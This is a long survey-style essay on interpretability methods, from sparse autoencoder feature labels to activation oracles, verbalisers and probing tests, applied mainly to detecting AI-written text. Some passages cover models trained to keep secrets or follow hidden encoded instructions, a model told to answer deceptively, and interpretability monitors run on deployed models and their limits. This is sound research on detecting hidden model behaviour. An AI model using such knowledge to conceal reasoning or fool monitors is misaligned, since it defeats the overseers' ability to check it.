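| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "Seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

Whether a detector should use the double colons is debatable. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk can be legitimate evidence if AI text has it consistently across contexts, and that the person responsible for a detector should decide case by case. That seems right, but counts from a single collection can't show consistency across contexts. GPT-4o may use double colons generally, or only because of how someone prompted it for these reviews. Readers can at least see this question from the readable classifier, but not from the neural detector's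 near-perfect score.

On the mixed texts, the most influential feature in the version with adapted SAEs responds to phrases such as "As an AI language model". The top features in the version with published SAEs include ones for web-page code and software licences, which indicate where a document came from more than how its author writes. For the machine-learning review that scored 8%, the largest contribution, −1.26, came from a feature labelled "academic peer review feedback context". The text counted as human partly because it was a peer review, which would be poor evidence if AI models also wrote peer reviews.

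### Labels that are too broad

One row of the table is hard to believe, because a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop is ordinary punctuation and surely appears in more than 30 of the AI-written reviews. The feature probably responds to something narrower than its label suggests. It comes from a network trained to detect AI text, so it may respond to this punctuation only where the hidden state already indicates a human author.

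Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", but every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", the label will probably be just "Tom", and it will still get a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the words that activated the features. About half of the labels were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

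The scoring method makes such errors easy to miss. In excerpts that do not activate the feature, the marked word is random, so the test will rarely include a "Tom" that the feature ignores.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such omissions directly. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new texts resembling the examples that activate it, and checked whether these activated it too. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found the new texts that failed to activate a feature almost as similar to the originals as genuine examples were. The 6% failure rate is low, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of the features they sampled, mostly the rarer and more complex ones.

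The sparsity penalty can cause these gaps. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can lower the penalty on an algebra text by activating only the algebra feature. The mathematics feature then stays inactive even though the text fits its label.

Some labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A label can also fail for a particular text. One of Dugan and colleagues' classifiers gave an AI-written interpretation of a newborn's blood tests an 89% probability of being AI-written. Almost all of the net score came from a feature whose label refers to phrases that AI models use "when declining personal questions". That label had passed a stricter threshold of 0.85, but the feature was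 responding to words such as "Please note that", and the text contains no refusal. The classifier was right and the feature is plausible evidence for its verdict, but someone who read only the label would be misled.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) adds that even an accurate label of this kind describes only when a feature is active, not what it changes in the network's later computation. Finding that out requires removing the feature and measuring the result. In Dugan and colleagues' classifier, the regression weight specifies exactly how the feature affects the score, but the neural detector has no equivalent.

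### Features that depend on the training run

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Only 30% of the features in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% did on a much smaller model. When they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had good labels, so a sensible label does not mean another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up a model's representations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

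Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the hidden states. The unstable features differed from run to run but together covered much the same part of the vector space.

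They also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Their features could still get high-scoring labels, though few of the features were stable. A high label score is therefore not evidence that the network learned the concept, for the same reason that a probe's accuracy means little without an untrained network for comparison.

This matters for authorship because the unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were mostly tied to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. Stylistic evidence often consists of these, and several of the strongest features in the peer-review audit are tied to them. Two experts could train SAEs on the same detector and give a court different lists of reasons for the same decision. Dugan and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs, which had fewer unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments (3–5%). But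 all of their SAEs started from one published collection, so their results do not show how many of the features would reappear in SAEs trained from scratch.

### Are SAE features better than ordinary probes?

If SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, classifiers trained on their features should perform well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, and a linear probe on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. The SAE probe beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. It also did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels.

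It also performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The SAE's approximation omits some of the information in the model's hidden states, so some disadvantage is to be expected.

This may not conflict with the strong results of Dugan and colleagues' versions built on the original Gemma model, because they compared those versions with a retrained network, not with an ordinary probe on the same hidden states. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary linear probes on an unmodified Llama model. The probes beat existing detectors by up to 11 points of AUC on unfamiliar kinds of text, and they needed only 10 to 100 training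 examples to do well. The advantage of Dugan and colleagues' versions on new collections may therefore come from leaving the language model unmodified, with the SAE adding only readability. Training an ordinary probe on Gemma's hidden states and testing it on the same four collections would settle this.

After results like Kantamneni and colleagues', Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that the negative results all concern concepts researchers specified in advance, such as "living room". They think SAEs are good at finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify. In one of their examples, researchers used an SAE trained on news headlines to produce candidate concepts, then selected those that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline. The resulting hypotheses were better than those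 from topic models or from asking a language model directly.

Kantamneni and colleagues' own search for surprises only partly supports this reply. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, the SAE feature that best separated the two classes responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary probe, applied to millions of words from other sources, also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found this flaw in the data without an SAE. They concede that an SAE has the advantage of separating the evidence into many features that one can examine individually, whereas a probe mixes all the evidence into a single direction.

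Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection, because researchers can check the concept directly in the texts once they have its name. A simple search for double colons in the peer reviews, for example, would show whether the label is accurate and how often human reviewers use the mark. The count could then replace the SAE feature in the classifier, which would make that part of the evidence traceable. This would be harder for a feature labelled "academic peer review feedback context", because the label doesn't describe anything as definite to count.

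## Can a language model put a hidden state into words?

A list of forty SAE labels leaves the reader to work out what the whole vector contains. Other methods give the vector itself to a language model, which describes it or answers questions about it. The network under study is called the target model, and the model that produces the words is called the verbaliser. It is usually a copy of the target, because a copy already computes with vectors of the same kind.

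The simplest methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training. They insert a hidden state into a prompt where a word's vector would normally go, and let the model continue. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried this with one vector per document, the average of a small language model's hidden states. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt introduced a scientific abstract instead, the model produced some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs degenerated into repetition.

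Barez and colleagues attribute such problems to the unfamiliar input, since ordinary training does not prepare a model to receive a hidden state in place of a word. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained the verbaliser to read hidden states. They put an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", before a conversation and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. The verbaliser then learned to answer those questions from the target model's hidden states. An attempt to reproduce LatentQA for *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* failed using the released code and trained model, although other groups have trained working verbalisers on the same data.

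### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to more kinds of question in *Activation Oracles*. "Activations" here are the numbers in a hidden state. They run the target model on a text and save the hidden states of one or more tokens at a chosen layer. They then write a prompt for the verbaliser, which they call the oracle, with the layer number, a placeholder for each saved vector, and a question. For three tokens of a film review, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

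After the oracle's second layer, they add a saved vector at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's hidden state at the placeholder and $v_i$ is the vector saved from the target. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ before adding it to $h_i$. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the rescaled vector is (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). Vectors from different layers can differ greatly in length, and rescaling puts them on the same scale. The oracle then produces an answer, and training adjusts the oracle's weights to make the correct answer more likely, while leaving the target model unchanged.

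The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind is Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and the second is yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved ones. Examples of this third kind need no labels, so any text can supply them. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

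Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, they used 20 versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. They prompted each version to reveal its word, saved the hidden states from the prompt, and asked the oracle what the word was. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the oracle had trained only on the ordinary Gemma model.

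The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In a second test, the target followed a hidden, encoded instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such earlier method. The oracles also matched or beat the best methods that use only prompts and outputs on two of the three secret-keeping tests. On the third, having the target complete a message beginning "The secret is" worked better.

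These results show that an oracle can extract information that is absent from the text, and how often it is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it usually gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

### Reading the vector or guessing the answer

A verbaliser can give a correct answer without revealing anything about how the target model works. It may recover the original text from the hidden states (text inversion) and answer from that. It may also rely on facts it learned in its own training. For the espresso reviews, it could recover enough of the text to report the missing commas, and the reader would learn nothing that the reviews didn't show.

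Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for both. They began with six kinds of factual question, such as naming a country's currency, that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalisers. A verbaliser trained on LatentQA's data averaged 0.64 when given the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama itself, given only the text and the question, also averaged 0.64. With another model, Ministral, the text-only version did better (0.68 against 0.61).

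They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. Its average score was again 0.64. The hidden states therefore contained enough of the text to answer the questions, so a good score on these questions is not evidence that a verbaliser extracts anything besides the text from the hidden states.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, so that it learned each person's country, favourite food and four other facts. They then gave the verbaliser hidden states from prompts about these people. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over the six facts.

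| Facts about the made-up people | Target learned them | Verbaliser learned them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | Yes | No | 0.33 |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | Yes | No | 0.04 |
| Invented foods, countries and so on | Yes | No | 0.00 |
| Invented, with at most ten options each | Yes | Yes | 0.24 |
| Invented, with at most ten options each | No | Yes | 0.27 |

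The verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time when countries matched names and 3% after the shuffle, so it had apparently been relying on the names. The last row is the strongest evidence against the verbaliser, because one that reported only what the target had learned would score zero there. Chance probably accounts for part of the last two scores, since there were so few options, but the verbaliser did no better when the target had learned the facts than when it hadn't.

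Part of the problem may be that the hidden states contained little information to read. A linear probe trained on them averaged only 0.25 where both models had learned the facts. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Their broader training raised accuracy from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to about 14% on the open models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The trained verbalisers seem to recover some of the target's own knowledge, but most of their answers are still wrong.

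*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar trouble with the publicly released oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be proved false, and when asked for specifics, the oracles gave made-up details with confidence. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove the incentive to guess from the text. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half, but plausibly answerable from the hidden states for that half. Training on these questions instead of Pan and colleagues' raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.44.

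They also found that some poor results came from the way researchers scored the oracles. On a test for flattery, one oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 0.50. It still gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. In another test, the task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the hidden states of the last 50 tokens, the original oracle scored higher than the target model did when reading the full text, but it averaged only 2.1 out of 5.

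Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of an oracle's answers were right. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Checking for agreement filters out random errors well, but it would not catch a verbaliser that makes the same guess from a person's name every time.

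### Rebuilding the vector from its description

The methods so far need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, avoids this by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state. It uses two copies of the target model. One describes a hidden state in a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

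Both copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the underlying texts. At that stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the hidden states. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

The two copies could develop a private code, so a false description could still produce a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

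The descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not make these rarer. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about general themes were more reliable than those about details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Anyone can check these statements against the text, but there is no equivalent way to check other kinds, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

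Editing a description offers some evidence about the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", although the edit succeeded only about half the time.

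In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Translating hidden states into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic uses tools that do this as the basis of monitors it runs on models in use. Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor can be useful despite frequent errors if staff check what it flags, but a forensic report that relied on a text description of a hidden state would need a much lower error rate.

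### Asking the model itself

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, without analysing its hidden states. The explanation is easy to get and usually plausible, but it may not be based on what led to the answer. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) compare such explanations with the model's internal states. A second language model extracts the concepts cited in the explanation, and the researchers then test whether each one played a part in the computation. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts that pass.

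They first applied this to two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. When the model answers "Sweden" and explains that the director was Ingmar Bergman, the explanation passes if Patchscopes can find Bergman in the hidden states. For correct answers, 48% of explanations passed with the smallest Gemma 2 model and 69% with the largest.

This version of the test has the same weaknesses as Patchscopes. The verbaliser might produce "Ingmar Bergman" because it has learned who directed *Persona*, whether or not the original computation used that fact. It might also miss a name that was in the hidden state, which would make a faithful explanation fail the test.

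For classification, Bhan and colleagues used a more direct test. They found a concept's direction by subtracting the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They then subtracted this direction from the hidden state and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. Among correct predictions, average scores ranged from 53% to 96% and did not rise steadily with model size. Gemma 2 9B scored 96% on news articles but 56% on legal documents, so a model's explanations may be faithful on one task but not on another.

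A linear probe distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations with an F1 of 0.61 to 0.75. On the two-step questions, shifting the hidden states in the "faithful" direction made 8–11% of the unfaithful explanations pass the test.

The score doesn't penalise omissions. Suppose a language model judges that one person wrote both espresso reviews, and its explanation cites only the missing commas. The explanation would still get full marks if the commas had a small effect on the judgement and the shared topic had a large one.

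### Verbalisers for style vectors

The closest existing application to authorship is Kim and Jurgens's decoder, which turns a style vector into a description of the style. LUAR produces vectors, not text, so a different model has to learn to describe them, which can be difficult. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to interpret Llama's hidden states, it scored at most 0.20 on any of the six kinds of factual question, while a copy of Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84.

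Kim and Jurgens's decoder did better than a language model given the texts, which suggests that a verbaliser can learn to read style vectors. But the decoder had been trained on descriptions of this kind and the language model had not, so a model trained in the same way on the texts themselves would be a fairer control. Like IXAM, a decoder that has only learned to describe style would miss a shared topic.

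## How can one test whether an explanation matches what the model does?

Probe results, cluster descriptions, SAE labels and verbalisers' answers are all claims about a network, and they need testing because they can be false. The easiest test is whether the explanation predicts the network's outputs, but false explanations often pass it. Harder tests involve changing the hidden states or the text and comparing the effect with what the explanation implies. Some false explanations pass these too if the researcher chooses the change badly.

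### Predicting the outputs

Suppose a network decides whether Anna or Ben wrote a review. Anna reviews coffee machines and never uses commas, while Ben reviews hiking boots and uses commas often. The network has learned to rely only on mentions of coffee, but the proposed explanation is that it relies on missing commas.

| Review | Network's answer | Answer the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
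| Coffee, no commas (all of Anna's) | Anna | Anna |
| Boots, commas (all of Ben's) | Ben | Ben |
| Coffee, commas added by an editor | Anna | Ben |
| Boots, commas deleted by an editor | Ben | Anna |

The explanation predicts the network's answer for every review that Anna or Ben actually wrote. Collecting another thousand of their reviews would not expose the error, because commas and topic would coincide in those too. Only the edited reviews in the last two rows expose it. Real writers' habits rarely coincide perfectly, but if these two coincided in 95% of reviews, the false explanation would still predict 95% of the network's answers.

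Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this kind of agreement behavioural faithfulness. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to give intermediate values at each layer close to those the network computes. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both give 5,050, but a description of the first program's steps would be wrong for the second.

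That standard suits explanations that spell out an algorithm. An explanation such as "the network looks for missing commas" gives no values for any layer, so it can't be compared with the network step by step. The practical alternative is to change something and test what happens. Comparing outputs can still rule an explanation out, since one that predicts them badly must be leaving something out. The correlation of 0.79 between the described clusters and LUAR's scores is this weaker kind of evidence.

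### Deleting a property from the hidden states

A probe can show that a property can be decoded from a network's hidden representations, but not that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removes that property from the representations and measures whether the network gets worse at its task.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property finds a direction $w$ in the vector space and bases its prediction on how far each vector extends along it. If $w$ has length 1, the projection

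$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

removes that part of the hidden state $h$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The probe then gets the same reading for every text. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues train one on the projected vectors, delete its direction too, and continue until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

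Almost any deletion changes a similarity score, so the effect of deleting one feature means little without knowing how much other deletions change the score. For example, the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.89. If a probe finds comma use along the third coordinate, projecting out that coordinate gives (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) and lowers the similarity to 0.80, which suggests that commas contributed to the score. Deleting only the first coordinate, which is unrelated to commas in this example, also changes the similarity, raising it to 0.95.

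Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat each test, deleting the same number of random directions instead. In a second control, after deleting the property, they give the model the correct label for that property as an extra input and retrain its last step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the deletion must have removed something else as well.

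One experiment applied the method to the final hidden states of BERT, which predicts the word at each position in a sentence. When its input included the words, BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy after deletion (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
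| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's performance. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, yet deleting them had the largest effect. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the effect of deletion (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in magnitude).

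The correlation is weak evidence. With only six properties, it would need to reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant. The number of deleted directions also differs greatly between properties, and deleting any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins its predictions. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because the deletions there were small. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have stopped using this information before the last layer. When they hid the words from BERT and deleted the boundary information at earlier layers, the middle layers mattered most.

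The random control also showed when a deletion was uninformative. With the words hidden, BERT's accuracy was 57% before any deletion. Deleting either grammatical relations or random directions lowered it to 4.7%, so this part of the experiment cannot show whether BERT relied on grammar.

Averages can hide large effects on a few kinds of words. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 part-of-speech tags, BERT's accuracy on hidden nouns fell from 43% to 34%, but its accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "rotate" for "and". A similar test on an authorship model would need to report function words separately, since much of the traditional evidence of style comes from them.

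### Completeness and selectivity

A deletion should remove all of the target property and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity. They measure both by training separate validation probes on other texts and applying them to the altered hidden states. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity, which compares real with random labels.

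After a perfect deletion, a validation probe should have no idea which value the property had, so it should give all $k$ possible values the same probability. Completeness is

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. If a probe for a yes-or-no property gives 0.9 and 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity compares a validation probe's probabilities for some other property before and after the deletion, and is 1 if they stay the same.

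Canby and colleagues tested sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the property to preserve was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). In BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. The deletion was far from complete, since a completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two possible values a probability of 83% on average.

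A related method, AlterRep, did much better. It uses the same probes but pushes the hidden state to the opposite side, as if the sentence were about "boys", instead of deleting the subject's number. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72. At most of the strengths tested, it made BERT predict the wrong verb form almost every time, although BERT was right on 98.6% of the unaltered sentences. Other methods, which search for a small change that makes a multilayer probe give the wrong answer, had a completeness of 0.73 to 0.89 but a selectivity of at most 0.40.

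Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of deleting a property. Real sentences can contain a plural noun such as "boys", but English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so no real sentence produces the hidden state that INLP is meant to create. The validation probes were not trained on such states, which may explain part of the low score.

Incomplete deletion makes negative results less certain, because the network may still use what remains. Elazar and colleagues found that after they deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers could recover most of it. INLP deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can use the rest.

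Poor selectivity is a greater danger for authorship. Suppose someone uses amnesic probing to test the comma explanation on Anna's and Ben's reviews, and the network's vectors contain only the topic. A probe for commas would still be perfectly accurate, because the coffee reviews are exactly the ones without commas. INLP would then delete the topic, the network could no longer tell the authors apart, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had relied on commas. This explanation would also pass both of Elazar and colleagues' controls. A random deletion would do less damage, and restoring the comma label would repair the network's answers, because the label also reveals the topic.

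Canby and colleagues guard against this by training their validation probes on a sample in which the two properties vary independently. For Anna and Ben, that would require coffee reviews with commas and boot reviews without them. Neither author wrote any, so the experimenter would have to create them by editing reviews.

### Decodable but unused, and the reverse

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state with one that the network computed for another input, instead of deleting something. The replacement is a state that the network does produce, but it may not fit with the other hidden states for the current input.

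Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into pieces and computes one vector, or token, for each. The network bases its answer on an extra summary token that gathers information from the others. They trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without error.

They compared an image containing shapes A and B with a copy containing only A, then patched the token for A from the two-shape image into the same position in the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images and linear probes could recover the count from these tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens more than 90% of the time, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. Probes on the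 summary token reached 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it affected the answer only in the last layers.

The order of the computation probably explains the mismatch. A shape's token can affect the answer only if a later layer passes its information to the summary token, and this transfer seems to have stopped near the end of the network. The middle-layer tokens apparently carried a rough version of the count. In one test, patching a token from a three-shape image into an image with one of those shapes raised the answer to 2, but never to 3. The probes had only 750 training images, which may also have lowered their scores on the middle-layer tokens. The experiment covers one network and 20 pairs of images, but anyone using probe accuracy to find the influential tokens there would have chosen the wrong ones.

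Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a language model. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. A linear truth probe on the hidden states at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They then used an SAE to split the hidden states into 16,384 features. They ranked these first by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and then by the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

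Deleting the features near the top of both rankings reversed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting equally many features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and deleting random ones reversed 1%. Every answer was still either "True" or "False", so the deletions had not simply broken the model. Five repetitions with different samples gave averages of 10.5% for the shared features, 5.9% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The probe-only features, however, shifted the probe's own score about five times as much as the shared features did.

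The truth probe had still found something relevant, since deleting its whole direction reversed 18% of the answers, and 16 shared features were enough for two thirds of that effect. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features mattered because they don't reflect how strongly each feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score reversed 17.6% of the answers, more than the shared features did. The gradient alone was no better than the weights, as its top 16 features reversed only 5%.

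In one run, the deletion changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so the deletion reversed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. It made the model more likely to answer "False" but not more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The effect depended on the number of features deleted. It peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features had the opposite effect. A statement such as "these features control a quarter of the answers" therefore holds only for a particular deletion. The main results also come from a single layer of a single model.

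Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, describe two further mistakes in reading such experiments. A probe sometimes finds the right answer in the hidden state when the model gives the wrong one, and it is tempting to conclude that the information got lost on the way to the output. They give a counterexample. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model score the two options as

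$$S = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always chooses option 0 and is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1. But one can recover $Z$ exactly from the second score, so the information did reach the output. An authorship system fails in the same way if its threshold is so high that it rejects every pair of texts, although its similarity scores may separate the authors perfectly.

The other mistake is to assume that a model normally uses a direction because steering along it works. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state to push the model towards an answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave the language model Pythia-1.4B a list of names and tasks, then asked for one person's task. Adding a vector that pointed towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. The model therefore responds to the probe's direction. But the added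 vector was half as long as the hidden state, and a network may respond to such a strong push along a direction that it hardly uses on its own.

### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the lessons of such experiments into a definition. An explanation is faithful, for a chosen set of changes, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which requires the explanation to predict the effect of each change before anyone makes it:

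$$\lvert \Delta - \hat{\Delta} \rvert \le \xi$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the output, $\Delta$ is the measured change and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. The second requirement is validity, which means that the changes must produce inputs or hidden states similar in kind to those that occurred in training.

Suppose an explanation attributes 0.15 of a similarity score of 0.80 to the absence of commas from both reviews. It predicts that adding commas to one of them will lower the score to 0.65. If the score only falls to 0.78, the prediction is off by 0.13, and the explanation fails at any tolerance below that. Under this definition, faithfulness depends on the changes tested and the tolerance, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that it should be treated as a matter of degree. For example, an explanation could accurately predict the effect of punctuation edits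 but not the effect of changing the topic.

Validity is required because training shapes a network's behaviour only on the kind of input it contains. For example, a network might be trained on texts with two to eight commas per hundred words, and its score might barely change within that range. No training example has constrained what it does at forty commas per hundred words. If the score collapses there, that shows only how the network responds to strange texts, and it would be wrong to conclude that it uses commas to attribute ordinary ones.

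Many tests of word importance run this risk because they delete words or replace them with a blank. A comment with all its nouns missing is unlike anything people post on Reddit. LUAR might give it a low similarity to the author's other comments because it is so odd, even if the nouns hadn't mattered. The same doubt applies to hidden states from which INLP has removed grammatical number, and to those changed by a steering vector half their length. Tiwari and colleagues checked the size of their change and found that deleting 16 shared features removed 5.7% of the hidden state's length on average. A small change is less likely to produce an unfamiliar hidden state, but it still can.

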